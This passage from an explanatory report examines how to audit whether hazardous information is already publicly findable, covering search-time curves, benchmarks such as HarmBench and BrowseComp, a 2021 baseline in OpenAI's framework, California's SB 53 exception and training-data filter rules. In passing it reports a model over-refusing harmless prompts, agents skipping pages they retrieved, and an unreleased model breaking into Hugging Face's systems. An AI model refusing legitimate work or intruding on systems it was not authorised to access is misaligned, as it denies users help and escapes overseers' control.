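With the two better search methods tested, the average document scored about 0.67 in a collection of half a million news articles and 0.59 in one of nearly 9 million web excerpts. The researchers' explanation is that a document in a larger collection competes with more documents for the top places. The collections also contain different kinds of text, so size may not be the whole explanation. But if the researchers are right, information can become harder to find as the web grows, even if no one removes it.

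The score doesn't measure how long a search takes or whether a particular person would succeed, and it assumes a suitable query. Sinha and colleagues used a program to write queries like those of someone looking for a document they already know about. A camera owner who types "shutter stuck open" without knowing of a relevant document would have more trouble finding one.

### Why one time limit is not enough

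Suppose 40% of searchers find fact A within ten minutes, but only 45% have found it after a day, because it is on one popular page and people who miss that page don't find it elsewhere. Fact B takes patient reading, so only 5% find it within ten minutes, but 80% do within a day. A ten-minute test would rank A as far more available, even though B is more available to someone prepared to spend months on a project.

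The effect shows up in real searches. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 puzzles for AI models that search the web in many steps. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its makers checked that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces a similar set built from more recent facts and reports how people did on both sets. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and a ten-minute test would have classed the answers to all of the solved questions as impossible to find.

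It is therefore better to plot the share of people who have succeeded against time, though the curve needs care when people leave early. Suppose 20 people search. Five succeed in the first hour, and five others then leave because their session is over. Of the ten who stay, four succeed in the second hour. Nine successes out of 20 is 45%, but that treats the five who left as failures. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who drop out of a study, multiplies the chances of getting through each hour without success:

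Success within two hours = 1 − (15/20 × 6/10) = 55%

This assumes that the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. That is reasonable if their session ended on schedule, but wrong if they quit because they were stuck. An audit should count people who quit for that reason as failures. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to AI agents, counting search steps instead of hours.

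### Reaching a page and believing it

Nearly every camera owner who searches for long enough will read a post advising them to keep the shutter blades dry. They will also read one advising them to oil the blades. If 90% reach the right post and 40% of those believe it:

F = chance of reaching the information × chance of recognising it = 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%

An audit that counted only page visits would report 90%. The BrowseComp puzzles are at the other extreme because their makers chose short, easily verified answers. Practical advice is often easy to find but hard to judge, so success on these puzzles is a poor guide to success in finding good advice.

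An audit should also count wrong answers separately from missing ones. People who found nothing might succeed with another hour, but extra time won't help people who are satisfied with a wrong answer, because they have stopped looking and have no reason to resume until the repair fails.

### Ten minutes on Google

The simplest way to measure how easily information can be found is to give someone a list of things to search for and a time limit. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful requests to test whether models refuse them. They wanted a model to be able to help more than a search engine could with many of these requests. To check, one of them spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets. It is unclear from the description whether the ten minutes were for each request or for all 20, which would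 be 30 seconds per request.

| Set of requests | Found by searching | Share | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct (earlier set) | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| AdvBench (earlier set) | 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| *HarmBench* requests with added context | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |

The intervals are wide because 20 searches is a small sample. Even if a search would succeed for 17% of requests like those in the last set, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 2.4% (0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.024), close to the 2.5% cutoff for a 95% interval. The sample is also too small to show whether the success rates for the first two sets differ. The intervals account for chance in which requests were sampled, but not for differences between searchers, because one person did all the searches.

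The zero is also partly a result of the test's design. Each request in the third set includes specific material, such as a profile of an invented person and an instruction to write an email that would persuade her of something false. Nobody has published that email, so no search will find it, but everything a person would need to know to write it may still be easy to find. The test measured only whether the finished product was online.

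Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. An interval of 10 percentage points either side requires about 100 requests, and rare successes require more. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a group of at least 100 people as a starting point for detecting something that about 1% of people achieve. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Raising that chance to 95% requires 300 people.

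### Throwing out what a search can answer

Test designers often search for the opposite reason, to remove questions that a search can answer. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, accept part of the already-public argument. They reason that a model that only repeats what is on the open web, however accurately, is unlikely to change what an attacker can do. (They add in a footnote that a model would still provide uplift if it found the information far faster than a person could.) So they set out to write questions about bacterial threats that traditional search tools can't answer.

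In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) narrowed more than 7,000 candidate questions to the 1,010 that make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They removed duplicates, checked quality, and assessed "uplift diagnosticity", which is essentially whether a user of traditional search tools could easily answer the question. Because the reduction reflects all three steps, it doesn't show how many of the candidate questions people could easily answer by searching.

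Their records of *why* search failed are more useful for an audit. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons:

- The information may not be on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
- The information was probably available but would have taken a long time to gather, possibly several hours.
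- The search gave a wrong answer.

Recording every failed search as "not found" would hide why it failed, and only some failures suggest that the information may be missing. Some searchers just need several more hours, which a curve of success over time would show. Others give a wrong answer because they don't recognize the right one. Complex questions also require analysis, which a filtered model could probably still do if someone gave it the documents, so failures on these questions are weak evidence for filtering.

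GPQA, a widely used science test, takes its name from "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes spent. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject scored 65%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the non-experts worked out roughly 12% of the answers ((34 − 25)/75) and the experts 53%.

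"Google-proof" is a bit strong, since it means only that these people mostly couldn't work out the right answer from what they found in about half an hour. The questions require several steps of reasoning, so they could be hard to answer even if all the necessary facts are in ordinary textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which left out questions that non-experts could answer with a search, has the same limitation as a measure of what is online.

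Keeping only the questions that testers failed to answer also makes those questions look harder than they are. With one tester, as in BrowseComp, a question that half of all searchers could answer within the time limit still has a 50% chance of being kept. *LiveBrowseComp* used three testers with 30 minutes each and dropped a question if any of them solved it. That reduces the chance to 12.5% (0.5³), but a question that 20% of people could answer would be kept about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A second group should therefore try the remaining questions before anyone treats the answers as hard to find.

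### Sending a model to look

AI agents could search for thousands of items far more cheaply than people could. Nobody seems to have published an audit of hazardous information that uses agents, but work on harmless questions shows two ways such an audit could go wrong.

First, the agent may already know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that models without search tools got between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts. When they had tools, more than half of their searches started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had read, so much of what looked like searching was checking those guesses. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection, the models' average success rate fell to 6%, compared with 26% when they answered the same questions from memory.

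On the newer questions, about obscure events from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% from memory. With search they scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People who tried both sets did equally well on each, so the newer answers were probably no harder to find, and the agents scored lower because they could no longer rely on knowledge from training. An agent trained on hazardous documents would have a similar advantage in searching for them, so testing with that agent would make the documents seem easier to find than they are for a person who doesn't know the right search terms.

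The other problem is that agents overlook what they find. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, agents that had retrieved a document supporting the right answer used it less than a third of the time. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from snippets, the short extracts shown with each link, without opening the page. These oversights make information seem harder to find than it is. The two errors bias the measurement in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

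An auditor can deal with some of this by first asking the agent every question without tools and separately reporting the ones it could already answer. Dropping those questions would make the subject look more obscure than it is, because models tend to know what many pages repeat. A filtered model might be a better agent, because it wasn't trained on the removed material. A developer also needs to know how often a filtered model succeeds with search to decide whether the filter is worth having.

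Refusals also need to be counted separately, because an auditor can't tell whether hazardous information is online if the agent declines to search for it. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of agents that track pathogens from genetic data, classifies each run as correct, incorrect or refused and excludes refusals from the pass rate.

### Clues in the training data

A filter scores too many documents for anyone to search for each one, but a developer can calculate clues to how easily each can be found, such as the number of copies, the age of the text and its language. *LiveBrowseComp* used similar clues, including audience size, popularity counts and the amount of mainstream coverage, to select obscure facts.

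Some evidence suggests that information is easier to find when it is older and more widely copied. Wang and colleagues checked how often a search agent came across the published answers to medical test questions while trying to answer them. This happened for 24% of questions from MedMCQA, a 2022 test, and about 1% of questions from MedXpertQA, a 2025 test. The researchers think older tests leak more because websites have had longer to index, copy and discuss them.

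These clues can also mislead. Developers usually delete duplicates before training, so they would have to count copies before that step, or every document would appear to have only one. A high count shows that people can easily find a claim, which doesn't help if the claim is wrong. For example, the advice to oil the shutter blades may well have more copies than the advice to keep them dry. The effect of age depends on the text, since a test question gets copied more over the years, while a 1931 patent may still be a scan that few search engines can read.

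Paywalls and language are harder to use as measures, because the training data leaves out much of what the developer would need to count. A developer whose crawler skips paywalled journals can't tell how many of their articles contain a method, and one who keeps only English text will miss copies in German. A low count could mean that the information is rare or that the developer didn't collect it.

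A developer could have people search for a few hundred items and check how well an item's number of copies, age and language predict how easily people find it. If the predictions are good, the developer can apply them to everything else. Otherwise, the developer will know not to base a rule on them.

### Who searches, and with what

People who write a question are poorly placed to test its difficulty, because they already know the answer and the words to search for. For *LiveBrowseComp*, people who had not helped write the questions tested their difficulty. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, a co-author did the searching, which probably made the requested information seem easier to find than it would be for someone new to the subject.

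Volunteers may give up sooner than an attacker would, which was also a concern in the uplift trials. In an audit, this makes information look harder to find than it would be for a determined person, which biases the result towards filtering. But conscientious volunteers may also check their sources more carefully than an attacker would, and so recognise more right answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that imitates an attacker's motivation, which could be done with a bonus for each right answer. They also expect most studies to recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

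It helps to set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for the searcher. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. Without such limits, a panel of "non-experts" may include people who can't understand the question, or it can fill up with graduates.

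The choice of questions also introduces bias. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these tests has planned a biological attack. An audit may therefore measure precisely how easy it is to find information of no interest to attackers, while omitting information they would look for.

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, as *WildSEEK* (2026) describes, and these answers can distort an audit as well as a trial. Information may seem easy to find only because a model has already found and explained it. The auditor can switch these answers off where possible, and should always record whether each answer came from a page or a model. Choosing the baseline includes deciding whether the people in the comparison should have AI answers. *WildSEEK* also cites research showing that people trust a model's response more when it comes with web search,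 which could make wrong answers harder to spot.

### A sample audit

Suppose a developer wants to know how available the knowledge needed to repair old folding cameras is. All the numbers are invented.

1. Two experienced repairers write 30 questions and an answer key. The questions are open-ended, so that nobody can score by picking from a list.
2. The auditor writes down the other inputs before anyone starts. The searchers have used a film camera but never opened one. They have a search engine with AI answers switched off, automatic translation, two hours per question and a fixed fortnight in March.
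3. A hundred searchers each get six questions at random, so 20 people look for each answer. They earn an hourly wage and a bonus for every right answer.
4. Software records which pages they open and when they submit an answer. Anyone who gives up early counts as not having found it.
5. Graders who don't know who wrote an answer, or how long it took, mark it right or wrong. They also check whether the pages the person opened contained the right answer.
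6. A filtered model attempts the same questions, first without tools and then with the same search engine.

The table gives the results for three of the questions, as numbers of people out of 20.

| Question | Opened a page with the right answer | Right within 10 minutes | Right within 30 minutes | Right within 2 hours | Submitted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the part that slows the shutter called? | 18 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 1 |
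| How should you treat the blades after cleaning? | 20 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| What should you mark before removing the front lens? | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The name of the part is easy to find for anyone with a couple of hours. All 20 people opened pages containing the advice about the blades, but 11 of them still got it wrong. All the correct answers came in the first half hour, so a longer limit would probably make no difference. Only seven people reached the advice about the lens, but six of them recognised it, and people were still finding it late in the session, so a longer limit might well raise the figure. Anyone relying on a single ten-minute test would have ranked the advice about the blades as almost as easy to find as the part's name, and concluded that the advice about the lens couldn't be found.

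With 20 people per question, these results are rough. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 97% for the part's name, 23% to 68% for the blades and 12% to 54% for the lens, so the audit doesn't show whether the blades or the lens question is harder. An average over all 30 questions would be more reliable, but less so than one from 600 independent searches, because each person did six searches and some questions are much harder than others. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* handles a similar problem by calculating a pass rate for each task and treating the tasks, not the runs, as the sample.

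Testing whether people can find single facts can also make a whole task look easier than it is. A searcher with an 80% chance of finding each of five facts would find all five only 33% of the time if the searches were independent, though more often if a single guide contains them all. The surest way to measure the difficulty of the whole task is to ask some of the searchers for the complete procedure instead of the separate facts.

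Six hundred searches of up to two hours each come to at most 1,200 hours. At $30 an hour, that is up to $36,000 plus bonuses, a small fraction of the $1.9 million that Active Site's laboratory trial cost. But the audit measures only whether people can find the instructions, not whether they could follow them.

### When the topic is hazardous

An audit's answer key contains verified answers sorted by how hard they are to find elsewhere. Such a file would make a decent repair guide if the audit covered cameras, but it would be extremely dangerous if the audit covered a weapons topic. An attacker with the file wouldn't have to search for the information or work out which sources to believe. When the US government released the Nth Country reports, its reviewers blacked out the list of public sources for much the same reason.

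Existing tests include several precautions. Zhang and colleagues had participants agree not to share the questions outside the study. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* has some public examples, but access to the full set is restricted. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark comes without an answer key, which Ackerman and colleagues say reduces the danger of including real pathogens. An audit needs answers so that graders can judge whether a searcher was right, but the graders can keep them separate from the questions and the results.

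Publication would also spoil the measurements. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from an older medical exam set and found that Google's research agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Publishing an audit's hazardous questions could make them easy to find in the same way, so the audit itself would change the availability it was measuring.

An auditor could instead test the procedure on a harmless topic, as this camera example does, but that can't show how available the hazardous information is. Ackerman and colleagues warn that there is generally less public information about laboratory work with dangerous, controlled organisms than with common ones, though there is sometimes a great deal about the dangerous organisms' history as weapons.

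For the real topic, a developer might use a small number of vetted searchers, give each of them only a few unrelated questions, and publish results only for broad categories. Outsiders would then have to take much of the audit on trust, so a second team with access to the questions should repeat part of it. The clues in the training data also need protection. If the developer keeps a file that scores every hazardous document by its estimated findability, someone could sort it to list the hardest-to-find documents first. The developer can avoid this by storing only the filter's decision on each document, but would then have to recalculate the scores whenever the threshold changes.

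## Choosing the baseline: which tools, which people, which date

For the camera audit, the auditor chose beginners, gave them a search engine without AI answers, and had them search during two weeks in March. Other choices can make the same information look scarce or plentiful. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, scored 61% on a set of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. Compared with expert biologists, who score about 31%, Beam could add a lot to what people know. But it adds almost nothing compared with the best of the 12 other open-weight models tested, which scored 60.7%.

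### A baseline fixed in 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline is the tools people had before chatbots were common.

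OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example baseline in its criteria for which risks to track. One of its five conditions is that a risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome using existing tools and resources without frontier AI. This resembles the already-public argument, but OpenAI counts the scale, the cost and the kind of attacker as part of the outcome. If only a government programme could have made a certain weapon in 2021, and a model enables a small group to make it, the risk is net new even if every relevant document was already on the web.

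The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to threats that meet every condition, so it might leave out an old danger that AI makes somewhat worse. The wording about scale and cost partly addresses this, but someone still has to decide how much cheaper an attack must become before it counts as a different outcome.

The main advantage of a fixed date is that it keeps AI out of the baseline. Otherwise a company could compare each model with the previous one, or with a search engine that displays AI-written answers, and find little difference. A fixed date also holds models tested in different years to the same standard.

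The disadvantage is that researchers can no longer give a control group the 2021 web, because some pages have disappeared, others have appeared, and search engines rank them differently. The practical substitute, used in the internet-only trials, is today's web with AI tools blocked, which includes whatever people have published since. Suppose a volunteer translated the German shutter patent into English in 2024. A model that explains the patent in English adds a lot compared with the 2021 web, but much less compared with today's. The wording of the High threshold doesn't settle which comparison is right, because it mentions only tools, and a search engine from 2021 could presumably find a page from 2024.

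This problem grows as new papers, videos and laboratory kits make some tasks easier without any help from a chatbot. A comparison with 2021 increasingly gives the model credit for other people's work. The threshold also becomes less informative once every new model passes it. Passing it still shows that these models need safeguards, but not which of them adds the most. OpenAI uses a later baseline to judge how much a model speeds up AI research, comparing how its researchers work with how they worked in 2024.

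A measurement can be imprecise even when the baseline is precise. In its safety report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the product as High capability but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates most of the framework to December 2023. OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason for the rewrite concerns the biological baseline, and OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

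The 2021 baseline also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework has three tiers for weapons risks, and the middle one repeats the High threshold. The lowest tier has no baseline date and covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts. OpenAI's examples include gathering public information within a field and giving step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. OpenAI therefore treats quite a lot of finding and combining information as a small addition to what is public. Its examples for the middle tier are closer to a conversation with an expert, including accurate troubleshooting and details that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the internet or manuals.

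*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar frameworks from 12 developers, but there is no standard baseline. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* tells staff to identify comparable models as a reference class before evaluating a new one. Reflection compares its models with open-weight models that people can already download.

### Public "in a substantially similar form"

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't regulate what goes into training data, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes an exception for public information.

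*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes a model's output if the same information is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. Another foundation model, the Act's term for a large general-purpose model, doesn't count as such a source. A developer can therefore leave such information out of the risk assessments the Act requires, whether or not it filters documents containing that information from its training data.

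Suppose a model combines thirty papers on crystalline glazes into one tutorial for beginners, and every fact in it comes from at least one paper. The Act doesn't define "form", so a developer could argue that anyone who reads all thirty papers has the same information. But on that reading, "in a substantially similar form" adds very little to "publicly accessible".

A more natural test is whether a person could get roughly the same thing elsewhere. Thirty papers that contradict each other and assume years of training are not roughly the same thing as a tutorial. The exception also refers to "a source", which suggests a single place, though lawyers often read the singular as including the plural.

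| What the model writes | Closest public source | Substantially similar form? |
|---|---|---|
| A passage quoted from one paper | The paper | Yes |
| A list of the papers with a summary of each | Their abstracts | Probably |
| A plain-English version of one paper | The paper | Arguable |
| One tutorial based on all thirty | A hobbyist's guide, if there is one | Only if the guide covers much the same ground |
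| Advice about a photograph of the user's failed glaze | None | No |

Whether the exception covers the tutorial can change without any change to the model. If a potter posts a good guide next week, it probably will. The potter could also post the model's own tutorial. A website isn't a foundation model, so on a literal reading the tutorial would stop counting towards catastrophic risk because someone had made it easier to find. A court might look at who wrote the text instead, but the Act doesn't require that.

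An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a model covered by the bill. If getting information includes understanding it, the thirty papers would probably not qualify for this exclusion, because an ordinary person can't follow them. SB 53 doesn't specify whose access counts, but it is stricter about AI sources. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, so a developer could have cited a smaller model as the public source, whereas SB 53 rules out every foundation model.

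The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no such exception. If someone misused a model, the developer's responsibility depended on whether its activities were a substantial factor in the harm and whether it could have foreseen and reasonably prevented that harm. Whether the information was publicly available would have been part of the evidence about what caused the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording is useful mainly as a contrast.

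### When other models count

SB 53 excludes other models from the baseline, but people can still use them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested how much 52 models would tell someone who simply asked. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, wrote 398 biology prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. They gave each model every prompt ten times.

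The most permissive model, which is open-weight, answered 379 of the 398 prompts, or 95.2%. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so someone looking for an answer would rarely need to try more than one. The strictest model refused 96.4% of the time, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts.

How much of this material counts as available therefore depends on which models are in the baseline:

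| Models in the baseline | Share of the prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 together with Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 60% |
| The most permissive of the 52 | 95.2% |

These figures are upper limits on the information people could get, because the researchers counted partial answers and answers with warnings, and didn't check whether the answers were right. Refusal rates also depend on how they are measured. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 47% of these prompts in the study by Marshall and colleagues and 61% when Reflection ran the same test with different graders and settings.

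A baseline that includes hosted models can go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested four of them in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A developer might leave hazardous text in its training data because a rival's hosted model already gives the answers, and the rival might then block them. Open-weight models are a more stable comparison because a downloaded copy stays the same.

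Reflection ran a small trial of Beam with Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, as the baseline. It recruited 20 people without a background in science or technology and gave them five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans on 14 points, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence of steps.

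| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The difference was not statistically significant, and one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That is plausible for most of the participants, who could hardly have done worse with the internet alone. But one person in ten made substantial progress with Kimi K3, and with a group this small, the true share of people who would do so could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Without an internet-only group, nobody can tell whether that person's result was due to the model or to their own ability.

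The trial suits Reflection's question of whether Beam adds to the existing risk. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", defined as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could get that rating while giving people considerable help, as long as comparable open-weight models already gave them as much.

### The ratchet

If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, small increases can add up, a slippery slope that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned about. Suppose 2% of beginners can make a crystalline glaze with the internet alone, each new model adds one percentage point, and developers treat any increase under two points as immaterial. No single model's increase would count as material, but after ten models 12% of beginners could make the glaze.

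| Release | Share who succeed | Increase over the previous baseline | Increase over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second model | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third model | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth model | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |

Each developer can accurately report an immaterial increase even though the success rate has tripled overall. If the baseline excluded AI, the second release would have reached the limit.

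Developers can reasonably reply that they can't prevent harm that existing models already make possible. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. If Kimi K3 gives an attacker everything Beam would, removing documents from Beam's training data protects no one from that attacker. A developer that ignored this would overestimate what its filter achieves, and might make its model less useful to biologists without reducing the risk.

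The reply is weaker when several developers are deciding at about the same time. In the earlier glaze example, 6% of beginners succeeded with an unfiltered model and 3% with a filtered one. Suppose two developers are about to release equally good models, and beginners can use either. If only one developer filters, beginners use the other model and 6% still succeed, so each developer can truthfully claim that its own filter would achieve nothing as long as the other doesn't filter. But if both filter, the success rate falls to 3%.

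Courts have long faced a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house. If either fire would have been enough, whoever started one can argue that the house would have burned anyway. Courts can avoid letting both people off by asking whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage, a phrase the June version of the RAISE Act also used. This test helps assign responsibility after the harm, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm a filter would prevent.

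The reply also applies less well to help that only a stronger model could give than to help that existing models already give. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed with the best unfiltered model already available, and 12% would succeed with a new model trained without a filter, or 6% with one. The filter would then lower the new model's success rate by 6 percentage points, even though the older model is still available. The real difference might be smaller, because users could get missing facts from the older model and paste them into the new one.

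OpenAI measures a model's biological capability against a 2021 baseline, but it considers other companies' models when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but OpenAI could still end up only slightly more careful. The first condition is a comparison with existing models, so the ratchet could still operate there.

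Developers' published evaluations would be more informative if they compared a new model with both the internet without AI and the internet plus the models people can already get. The first comparison shows how much risk has accumulated, and the second shows how much this release adds. To judge a filter, a developer should also estimate its effect with and without similar filters at other companies. If the effect is large only when other companies filter too, that is an argument for a common rule.

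### Novices and specialists

The baseline also depends on who uses the tools. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, whereas Reflection recruited people who had studied other subjects. A model might help OpenAI's novices considerably and still leave Reflection's with a score of zero, so finding no benefit in one group is weak evidence about the other.

Suppose an auditor gives novice potters and specialists in glaze chemistry two hours to answer three questions about crystalline glazes. They can use the web but not AI. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group who find the right answer and recognise that it is right.

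| Question | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the crystals form? | 85% | 99% |
| How fast should the kiln cool for this clay? | 20% | 80% |
| Why did the crystals turn cloudy? | 3% | 45% |

If a developer counts information as available when at least half of the searchers find it, the kiln's cooling rate is available to specialists but not to novices. Both groups have the same papers to search, but specialists know the technical terms, can tell which results apply to their clay, and may remember where they once read about the rate.

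It might seem obvious to use specialists as the baseline, since they are more likely to succeed at the rest of the task. But there may be far more novices. Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 specialists need the cooling rate. An unfiltered model would raise the share who get it to 90% in both groups, while a filtered model wouldn't help with this question at all. Of those who get the answer, 1% of the novices and 50% of the specialists go on to make a good pot. The number of extra good pots due to the unfiltered model is then:

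- Novices: 1,000 × (90% − 20%) × 1% = 7
- Specialists: 20 × (90% − 80%) × 50% = 1

A developer that tested only specialists would have classed the information as available and overlooked seven of the eight extra pots. If only one novice in 1,000 could make a good pot after getting the answer, novices would account for 0.7 extra pots, slightly fewer than the specialists' one. An audit can't show how many novices or specialists would attempt the task, or how many would succeed. A developer that keeps a document because specialists can easily find it is therefore assuming that few novices would succeed with the model's help.

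## Writing availability into a filter criterion

Before anyone labels a document, a developer has to turn judgements about who can find what into a written rule. A hazard criterion could treat availability in one of four ways:

- exempt everything public
- ignore availability and consider only the hazard
- remove hazardous content only if it is hard to find
- judge the hazard first, then use availability to set priorities among the hazardous content

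### The case for and against each rule

Exempting all public information keeps the most text and never removes something an attacker could look up. It also stops a company from using a weapons rule to keep public facts from its users. But nearly all training text is public, so the filter would remove almost nothing. A developer could narrow the exemption to what a beginner can find and recognise within an hour or two, but the rule would then depend on how easy information is to find, which takes work to measure.

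A criterion that ignores availability is much easier to apply, because a classifier can judge the hazard from the text alone. It also stays the same when somebody posts a translation or a website closes. Its defenders can also argue that users lose little when a model lacks a widely available fact, since they can open a textbook instead. But such facts come up constantly in documents full of other useful material. Removing those documents could badly damage a model's general scientific knowledge while barely hindering misuse.

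A rule that filters out only hard-to-find information would remove what a model is least able to recover with a search tool. But such information is often rare, and models learn rare facts badly. How often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). The rule could therefore remove text that the model would have learned little from and keep the text it learns from most.

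A fact can be hard to find without being rare. It may appear in hundreds of specialist papers that no beginner would open, and a model trained on those papers may learn it well. Facts like these are probably the best targets for a filter.

Using availability only to set priorities limits the damage from misjudging it. A mistaken estimate moves an item up or down a list, whereas under an exemption it could exempt a whole subject from filtering. But somebody has to decide how far down the list to filter, and a company that wants a more capable model has a reason to stop early.

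### A precedent from maps

American officials faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 2001, when federal agencies began taking maps and other geographical data off their websites in case terrorists used them. RAND examined the problem for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and published *Mapping the Risks* in 2004. It proposed putting three questions to each source, in this order:

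1. Would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Is it readily available elsewhere, including by going to look?
3. Do the security benefits of restricting it outweigh the costs to society?

RAND's researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% looked both useful and hard to replace. They found none that was essential to an attacker. By then, agencies had withdrawn the few that were both useful and unique.

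To test whether the federal information was unique, the researchers looked for it elsewhere. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), a press release about the study, reports more than 300 sources outside the federal government. One offshore oil platform on a federal map also appeared on nautical charts, because boats have to avoid it. A scuba-diving magazine described the conditions around it, and a television episode took place on board.

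The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across US agencies, drew on this work in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). The guidelines use much the same three tests. Agencies should restrict data only if it poses a risk, it is the only source of the sensitive information, and the harm to security outweighs the data's benefits. If the information is easy to observe or available from open sources, the procedure ends and the data stays public.

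The guidelines make the already-public argument official policy. This is sensible for maps, since hiding the location of a police station achieves nothing when it is in the telephone directory. The guidelines also define availability broadly, counting material that people must pay for and some material with limited distribution as open sources.

The precedent is weaker for language models because they combine sources for anyone who asks, and RAND's study left out any new information that someone might create this way. The study did not rule out that an attacker could learn more from many pieces together than from each alone. The guidelines also describe data derived from several sources as a special challenge, and advise agencies to assess the result separately.

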